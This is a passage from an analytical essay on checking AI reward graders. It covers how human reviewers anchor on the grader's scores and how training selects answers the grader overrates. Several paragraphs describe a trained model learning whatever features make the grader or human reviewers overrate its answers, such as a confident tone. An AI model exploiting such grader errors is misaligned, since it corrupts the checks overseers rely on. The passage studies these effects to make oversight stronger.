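In Schroeder and colleagues' text-labelling experiment, GPT-4's suggestions still influenced panels of five workers when four of them, instead of three, had to choose the same label. At this stricter threshold, the panels' labels matched 24% of GPT-4's without suggestions and between 56% and 65% with them. Unaided panels labelled only 4 excerpts as showing that people based their vaccine decisions on data, whereas panels that saw the suggestions labelled 19 that way.

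Copying is a partial exception. If 44% of reviewers copy independently of each other, the chance that three reviewers all copy the 9 is 0.44³, or about 9%. An organisation that investigates whenever any of the three disagrees with the grader by at least 3 points would catch the example answer 91% of the time. If it averages their ratings first, it loses most of this advantage, because two copied 9s and an honest 4 average 7.3, which is within 3 points of the grader's 9.

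Replacing people with a second language model doesn't guarantee an independent check, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores also bias language-model judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, found that averaging repeated calls to the same judge made scores more stable but not more accurate.

### How training selects overrated answers

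The calculations so far assume that the grader's errors occur at random among the answers a reviewer checks. Training changes this because it makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or overrated.

Suppose answers have a mean quality of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the grader adds an independent error with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. Its scores then have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1. If a model writes 16 answers to each prompt, the highest score averages about 8.7, which is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of the 3.7-point advantage. On average, the top-scoring answer has a true quality of about 6.9, and the grader overrates it by about 1.9 points.

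Selection has raised the average quality of the answers in this example from 5 to 6.9. But the grader, whose errors average zero across all answers, is now off by an average of 1.9 points on the answers it rewards. A check on random answers before training would miss this error. A blind check on the winning answers would find all of it, while an anchored check with a weight of 0.44 would find only about 1 point.

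Reinforcement learning repeats this process many times, and the model can learn whatever feature leads the grader to overrate an answer. Wu trained reward models on preference labels, some of which he had deliberately reversed, and used each model to choose the best of up to 64 answers. In an extreme case, with half of the labels reversed, choosing from more answers kept raising the corrupted reward model's score but brought no improvement according to a reward model trained on the original labels. The highest of 64 scores will nearly always beat the highest of 8, so a rising reward is weak evidence of quality.

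Training helps the check catch the rare answer that is overrated by 6 or 7 points, because a larger blind gap is easier to catch. Milder overrating is a bigger problem. In the example, the average excess of 1.9 points would not trigger the 3-point rule even in a blind check, and anchoring would make it look like a 1-point difference in taste. An organisation would notice it only by examining the average gap across many high-scoring answers.

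Reviewers may also resist bad scores more than the model assumes. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 when it was worse than their own. With that weight, the engineer in the example would give the answer 5.5, leaving a gap of 3.5 that the rule would catch. But an AI model that learns to score well with a grader may learn things that also impress people, such as a confident tone. Reviewers would then find it harder to recognise its answers as overrated, and hiding the score would help only partly, because reviewers who couldn't see it would overrate the answers too.

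Anchored ratings can cause further problems if developers use them to train the grader. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if the conditions under which people label answers distort their labels, a reward model can learn the distortion and training can amplify it. That argument is theoretical, and the simple model gives some grounds for optimism about repeated corrections. If the grader fully learns from the engineer's 6.2, it will give similar answers 6.2 in the next round. She will then rate them about 5.0, and about 4.4 in the round after that. Each round shrinks the error to 44% of its previous size. This works only if the organisation uses small corrections as well as large ones, and if the same kind of answer keeps coming back, which it may not if the model being trained has developed a different weakness by then.

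### When following the score improves the rating

A good reason to let reviewers see the score is that two unbiased judgments with independent errors are more accurate combined than either is alone.

Let σ_b² be the variance of the reviewer's blind errors and σ_g² the variance of the grader's. The error of the combined rating has the variance:

(1 − *w*)² × σ_b² + *w*² × σ_g²

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives 2*w*σ_g² = 2(1 − *w*)σ_b², and so:

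best *w* = σ_b² ÷ (σ_b² + σ_g²)

If both have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best weight is 0.5, which gives the combined rating an error of 1.06 points. A weight of 0.44 is almost as good, at 1.07. Even a weight of 0.2 reduces the error to 1.24. By this standard, the engineer's 6.2 is close to ideal.

A grader can improve a reviewer's rating even if it is less accurate than she is. If she gives its score a weight of 0.44, seeing the score makes her rating more accurate as long as the standard deviation of the grader's errors is less than about 1.9 times that of her own.

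Some experiments support this case. Riley and colleagues found that translators who started from a language model's error marks were slightly faster and produced better annotations than those who started from scratch, as measured by agreement with annotations that people had checked twice. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), preference labels made by people and language models together matched a set of original human labels better than labels made by either alone.

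*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), however, describes an experiment in which people edited a language model's judgments of whether search results were relevant, with no obvious benefit over using the unedited judgments. This result would be expected if the editors left most of the judgments alone, but it could also occur if the judgments needed little correction.

Language-model graders often seem too generous, so the assumption that their errors are unbiased is doubtful. GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 0.43 when *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used it to judge suggested improvements to software. Adding a sentence asking it to be conservative improved its agreement with people only moderately. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge's most common mistake was to credit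 an answer for meeting a criterion that people thought it had missed. The researchers prefer this to excessive strictness because their aim is to rank models. In training, excessive generosity is worse because a model can exploit undeserved credit.

Graders also differ in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores could differ by as much as 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. At least one of them must have scored far above or below the human raters, which the correlations did not show.

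Bias reduces the best weight. If the grader overrates a group of answers by β points on average, the formula becomes:

best *w* = σ_b² ÷ (σ_b² + σ_g² + β²)

With standard deviations of 1.5 and overrating of 3 points, the best weight to give the grader's score falls from 0.5 to 0.17. A reviewer who still gave it a weight of 0.44 would have a typical error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 if she had never seen the score. Giving the score that much weight therefore improves her ratings of ordinary answers but worsens her ratings of answers that training has selected for being overrated.

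### Accurate ratings and independent measurements

Showing reviewers the grader's score can undermine their check of the grader, even when it improves their final ratings. A developer who wants the best label for an answer should use all the available evidence, including the score, but measuring the grader's error requires evidence that the score hasn't influenced.

Under the formula for the best weight, a sensible reviewer gives more weight to a grader that has been more accurate, so she will record less disagreement if it stops being accurate. With a weight of 0.9, a grader that suddenly began to overrate answers by 5 points would appear to be off by half a point.

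A reasonable objection is that when the grader gives a 9 and a blind reviewer gives a 4, some of the 5-point gap is probably the reviewer's mistake. If both are equally reliable and unbiased, the best guess at the true quality is 6.5, which puts the grader's error at 2.5 points. On this view, an anchored reviewer's 6.5 gives a better estimate of the grader's error on that answer than the blind reviewer's 4.

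The objection is correct for a single answer if the reliabilities are known, but the purpose of a reward check is to find out what they are. The objection also fails for averages. Over many answers, the blind reviewers' random mistakes cancel out, so the average blind gap approaches the grader's true bias. The average anchored gap approaches only a fraction 1 − *w* of that bias, no matter how many answers the reviewers rate.

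An organisation that collects blind ratings first can use them to measure the grader's error and then combine them with the grader's scores to produce better labels. When Jain and colleagues divided sentences between people and an AI, the gain in accuracy came from human ratings made without the AI's help. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) also kept their check independent in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. Their three annotators each wrote a grading rubric and graded the answers before seeing the automated rubric or score.

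## Hiding the score, delaying it or warning reviewers

An organisation that wants rewards checked independently can hide the grader's score, reveal it only after the reviewer has rated the answer, or show it with a warning. It can also make it easier for reviewers to disagree with the grader, pay them for accuracy, or have a second language model do the checking instead.

### Hiding the score

Hiding a score can be as simple as removing a column from a spreadsheet. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a language-model judge scored 480 responses, and an econometrician then rated 50 of them with the judge's column hidden. The two agreed on 90% of the 50 responses and never differed by more than a point. Anchoring can't explain this agreement because the econometrician didn't see the judge's scores. But there was only one reviewer. All 50 responses also came from the same model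 that served as the judge, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge scores other models.

Reviewers can also pass a score's influence to each other, as the German defence lawyers did with the prosecutor's demand. The two raters for *Tiny Moves* (2026) therefore saw neither the model's judgments nor each other's. The researchers also derived a strict human standard that counted an error only if both raters had flagged it.

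Having several blind raters also shows how much people disagree among themselves. For *PieArena* (2026), two annotators rated 96 negotiation transcripts without seeing any judge's output. Their ratings correlated at 0.76 for the negotiators' reputation and 0.64 for the number of lies, so no judge could be expected to match them perfectly. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge's scores correlated weakly with people's ratings of outreach messages and acronyms, but the people's ratings correlated about as weakly with each other. Showing everyone the judge's scores would have raised both kinds of correlation and concealed how subjective the tasks were.

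It may also be worth hiding the name of the model that wrote the answer. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* when they had people check a judge's scores on 170 forecasting events. The main experiment in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* suggests why it could matter. Its 162 participants read a description that could make a chatbot seem stronger or weaker than it was, then worked with the chatbot. Before using it, those who read an inflated description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read an understated one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The participants were rating a chatbot rather than single answers, but an engineer who knows that an answer came from the newest version of a model might also rate it generously.

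*AI Knows Best?* (2025) provides direct evidence that hiding an AI's output prevents mistakes. In its experiment, tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw none of its suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes than those who saw them. Online workers followed wrong suggestions more often than tutors did in most display formats, but without suggestions the two groups did about equally well on these questions.

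Hiding the output doesn't necessarily slow reviewers down. In the main experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without GPT-4's suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them. Workers probably spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, but there was no sign that showing the suggestions saved time.

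Blind scoring can take more effort than approving a score. *RobustMAD* considered it but rejected it because experts would have had to give five related scores to each of 370 answers, or 1,850 scores. Instead, the experts agreed or disagreed with the automated judge on each answer, which took 370 decisions. Blind scoring of 74 answers would have taken the same number. The smaller sample would have widened the 95% margin of error on an agreement rate of 94% from about 2.5 percentage points to 5.5, but it would have removed an anchoring bias that could plausibly have been just as large.

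The other drawback is that reviewers don't see what the grader detected. If that information is all in the score, an analyst can recover it later by combining the score with the blind rating. Information in a written comment is harder to recover. Suppose a comment from the grader flags that an answer recommends an adult dose for a child. A reviewer who never sees the comment may miss the error and give the answer a 7, and the check will then count her oversight as the grader's mistake.

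### Delaying the score

When the score is delayed, the reviewer first rates the answer, then sees the grader's score and comment and can give a second rating. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction and explanation, identified the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it, and gave a final prediction and confidence rating. A change in confidence can show that the AI influenced someone even when their prediction stays the same.

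In a reward check, the software would save the engineer's initial rating of 6 before showing her the grader's 9, then record her revised rating of 7 in a separate field. The organisation could use the 6 to measure the grader's error and the 7 as a possible training label. If the 7 overwrote the 6, the organisation would lose the rating she gave before seeing the grader's score.

In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products from their descriptions, then rated them again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and after reading the reviews themselves. Half read the summary first, and the rest read the reviews first. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

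If a grader's score influences reviewers the way the summary did, reading the answer first should weaken that influence. The experiment doesn't show whether reading alone is enough or people must also commit to a rating first, because everyone gave ratings at every stage.

People can still be influenced by a score they see after committing to a rating. The general practitioners who estimated cancer risk had all recorded a first estimate, yet they gave the calculator's figure an average weight of 0.54. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues) cites a field experiment in which 47% of scientific reviewers changed their scores after seeing those of other, fictitious reviewers. Therefore, only the rating recorded before seeing the grader's score is an independent check on the grader.

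Reviewers may also cling to their own first rating and ignore good information that arrives later. Liu and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, published in 2024, with 108 computer science researchers. Each spent half an hour reviewing the same invented paper. The control group saw an animated graph in which the paper's method improved a result from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. For the other group, the animation froze on its first frame, which showed an improvement only to 2.23.

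The researchers told participants the study was about new media in scientific papers, and the review form asked for comments on the animated figures. When people in the second group said they hadn't seen any, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews. Blaming a fault gave reviewers no reason to punish the paper's authors for the weak first result. If reviewers weren't anchored, their revised scores should have matched the control group's.

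| Score | First score with the frozen graph | Revised score | Control group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The evaluation score measured how well the evidence supported the paper's conclusions. Reviewers revised it slightly past the control group's average. They moved the overall score about three quarters of the way to the control group's average. Neither revised score differed significantly from the control group's, so the trial found no clear evidence of anchoring.

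The study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the overall score. The researchers estimated the chance that a random control reviewer gave a higher overall score than a random reviewer in the other group, where 50% means no difference. For the revised scores, the estimate was 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 61%. For the first scores, given before anyone had seen the working graph, it was 59%, which lies inside that interval. In an exploratory analysis, the 13 less confident reviewers in the other group gave an average final score of 5.62, compared with 6.15 for the 13 in the control group. The confident reviewers averaged 6.00 in both groups.

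Reviewers who see the grader's score only after rating might cling to their first ratings. The trial suggests that people can revise a rating when they learn that it rested on faulty evidence, but a grader's score is a weaker reason to revise because it is only another opinion. If they did cling to their first ratings, the second ratings would be less useful as labels, but the first would still measure the grader's error.

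### Warning reviewers

A warning leaves the score on the screen and takes almost no effort to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and diagnosed an invented disease by judging which colour was more common. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, all of which had a 60-to-40 split of colours. Participants then diagnosed 25 more pictures without the AI.

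In the first experiment, some participants learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest heard nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates for the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

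| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

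In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, only the group that read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group that read nothing, and only in the second half of the pictures with AI advice. The two groups that received accuracy figures did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that stressing an AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy.

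The same general warning cut errors by about 12 percentage points in the second experiment but only 3 in the third. Given how much participants varied, the gap between the two effects is only a little over one standard error, so the true effect could be the same in both, perhaps around 8 points. In the third experiment, people working alone made errors on 4% of these pictures, so a warning that lowered the rate from 35% to 27% would still leave most of the extra errors.

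Participants knew the AI made mistakes. Those in the first experiment who were told nothing about its accuracy estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, compared with an actual 17%. They still followed many of the wrong ones.

Warnings about arbitrary numbers have done no better. Timothy Wilson and colleagues, who ran the experiment in which people copied out pages of numbers, reported in 1996 that people found anchoring difficult to avoid even when forewarned. In the survey of scientists rating papers, explaining that the access code would serve as an anchor also showed no clear benefit.

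Warnings about AI may work somewhat better than warnings about random numbers. People already know that a random number is worthless, but a warning about an AI can change how much they trust its advice. It should therefore reduce the movement toward the AI's score that comes from trust, while leaving any pull from the number itself. But this depends on the warning being new to them. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Vered and colleagues in which participants learned about an AI's limitations, knew they could overrule it, and still followed its wrong advice.

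Warnings can also make people too suspicious. In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute found no increase in errors on the pictures the AI got right, but these were so easy that hardly anyone got them wrong. They also cite research in which a warning about bias made people distrust a fair model. In a reward check, a reviewer who deliberately moves away from the grader's score will make the grader look worse than it is, and the organisation won't know by how much.

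### Effort and pay

Reviewers may accept a score because rejecting it takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables and accepted or rejected one figure in each. Half of the workers had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's.

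This small extra task made people reject fewer figures, whether the figures were wrong or correct. They missed more of the AI's errors as a result, but their overall accuracy didn't suffer. It was 68% with the extra task and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared in the researchers' regression. An organisation that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to object to the task, but when people are checking the AI, the extra work makes them agree with it more often whether it is right or wrong.

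Common review software also makes it easier to agree with an automated judge than to disagree. In LangSmith, for example, only a reviewer who disagrees has to type a score. Requiring every reviewer to fill in an empty box would make agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort. It wouldn't remove anchoring, since the general practitioners had to retype their own estimates even to keep them unchanged, and they still moved a long way toward the calculator's.

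Paying for accuracy didn't help. Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 payment, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Perhaps the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. But the pattern of errors suggests that many workers lacked knowledge rather than motivation, and a bonus is unlikely to help a reviewer who doesn't know the right answer. The workers caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for which emissions to count.

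Seeing the AI make mistakes early on did not make people more cautious either. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven. Starting each session with a few obviously bad scores is therefore an unreliable way to make reviewers more critical.

People with a lower opinion of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Recruiting only sceptics on this evidence would be risky, because four of the seven figures used to measure accuracy were wrong, which favoured suspicious people. With a grader that is right nine times out of ten, the same people might do worse than everyone else.

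### Asking a second model

An earlier score can also influence a language model used as a second reviewer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, published in August 2026, reports a test in which eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt included only the task, the text and the grading criteria. Another also included the fact that the text was a revision, the attempt number and the score an earlier judge had supposedly given. That score was a random number below the pass mark of 4.

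The extra information lowered the ratings that seven models gave by more than chance would explain. Ratings fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. All of these models are older than the best ones now available, so the effect may differ in size for newer models. The prompt with the score also contained several other details, so part of the effect could come from learning that the text was a revision.

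The researchers then tried two remedies on a single summary rated by GPT-4.1. They instructed the model either to disregard earlier scores and revision details or to analyse the text step by step before scoring it.

| Instruction | Rating without an earlier score | Rating with one | Change | Extra rating per point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
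| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Without a remedy, the model behaved much like an anchored person. The earlier scores averaged about 2.5, so the fall from 4.25 to 3.82 moved the rating 24% of the way to that average, close to the 0.27 in the last column. With the warning, the rating no longer rose and fell with the earlier score, but it still dropped by almost half a point whenever an earlier score was present. The last column doesn't capture this drop, so reading it alone would suggest that the warning had worked.

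The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. On 219 messages, showing it a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% with or without the label. One summary and one set of messages are too little to show when a warning will work. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is simpler, and it is easier to do with a model than with a person because a new conversation starts without the score.

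Showing a model the correct answer in its prompt might have a similar effect. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) compares how people and models judge whether two database records describe the same thing. When the prompts revealed the correct label, the models' scores correlated with those of blind annotators at 0.78 to 0.87 for non-matching pairs, but only 0.23 to 0.41 for matching pairs. The researchers consider this compatible with anchoring but not proof of it. The annotators gave every matching pair a high score, which left little variation for the models' scores to correlate with.

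Even a second model that works blind may share the first one's blind spots, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a blind person's.

### A randomized show-or-hide audit

An organisation can measure how much scores influence its own reviewers by hiding the score on a random share of items. It then doesn't have to rely on weights measured in pathologists or doctors. Software should choose the items, since reviewers might prefer to see the score on difficult ones. Everything else, including the rating form, should stay the same.

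Since anchoring multiplies the average gap between the grader's scores and the reviewers' ratings by 1 − *w*, comparing the shown and hidden items gives the weight:

*w* = 1 − (average shown gap ÷ average hidden gap)

Suppose the grader scores a model's best-rewarded answers 1.9 points higher than reviewers do when its scores are hidden, and 1.06 points higher when they are shown. The weight reviewers give the grader's score is then 1 − 1.06 ÷ 1.9, or 0.44.

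This calculation breaks down if the grader is right on average, because the hidden gap is then close to zero. A regression avoids the problem. The analyst fits one line predicting ratings from the grader's scores on hidden items and another on shown items. The slope is the increase in the rating for each extra point the grader gives, and anchoring makes the line for shown items steeper:

*w* = (shown slope − hidden slope) ÷ (1 − hidden slope)

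If the slopes are 0.72 and 0.50, the weight is 0.22 ÷ 0.50, or 0.44 again. Both versions are worth calculating when possible. GPT-4.1's response to the warning shows that ratings can stop following a score's value but still shift because a score is there.

The number of ratings needed depends on how much the gaps vary. If the blind gaps have a standard deviation of *s* and an average of *g*, and everyone moves partway toward the score, estimating *w* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence takes roughly this many ratings in each group:

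*n* = 2 × (1.96 × (1 − *w*) × *s* ÷ (*m* × *g*))²

The table uses a weight of 0.44, a standard deviation of 2 points and a margin of 0.1. The regression row assumes that blind ratings and the grader's scores correlate at 0.50 and have the same variance. The last column assumes that reviewers copy the score 44% of the time and otherwise ignore it, which makes the ratings they give with the score shown more variable.

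| Method | Ratings per group if everyone moves partway | Ratings per group if some copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap of 1.9 points | 270 | 470 |
| Average gap of 1 point | 960 | 1,440 |
| Average gap of 0.5 points | 3,900 | 5,500 |
| Regression | 720 | 1,290 |

A margin of 0.2 requires only a quarter as many ratings. For highly rewarded answers, that is about 70 to 120 per group, enough to distinguish a weight of 0.44 from zero. For ordinary answers, the regression requires about 180 to 320. These figures assume that the score is shown on half the items and hidden on the rest. Hiding it on only a fifth of the items would require about 56% more ratings overall if every reviewer moves partway toward the score.

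Estimating the weight from average gaps would take fewer ratings if the gaps varied less. In the check by Yang and colleagues, blind ratings differed from the judge's scores by an average of 0.42 on a five-point scale. If those differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 0.53, or 1.2 on a ten-point scale. If everyone moves partway, using a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 2 would cut the ratings needed in the three average-gap rows by almost two thirds. It wouldn't change the regression row, which depends on the correlation between the ratings and the grader's scores.

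Collecting more ratings from the same few people can't show precisely how reviewers in general behave. If the weight each reviewer gives the displayed score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across reviewers, a sample of ten leaves a margin of error of about 0.19 on the average weight, however many answers they rate. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 35 reviewers. This matters less to an organisation that always uses the same ten reviewers and only wants to know about them.

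Alternating between shown and hidden scores could also bias the ratings made without scores if reviewers learn to rate like the grader. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made some of its mistakes after it was turned off. This would shrink the difference between ratings made with and without scores, making *w* look too small. Never showing scores to a few reviewers would reveal the problem, because their ratings would differ from those the other reviewers made when scores were hidden.

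The hidden ratings are useful even before the estimate of *w* is precise. With 270 of them and a standard deviation of 2 points, the organisation would know the grader's average error to within about 0.24 points. It might be tempted to save money by hiding few scores and using *w* to correct the anchored ratings:

estimated blind rating = (shown rating − *w* × grader's score) ÷ (1 − *w*)

For an answer with a shown rating of 6.2 and a grader's score of 9, a weight of 0.44 gives the right blind rating of 4.0. But a weight of 0.34 would give 4.8 and 0.54 would give 2.9, so an error of 0.1 in the weight changes the result by about a point. The correction also fails for reviewers who copied the score. If the audit finds a large weight, the organisation should hide the score on every item it uses to test the grader.
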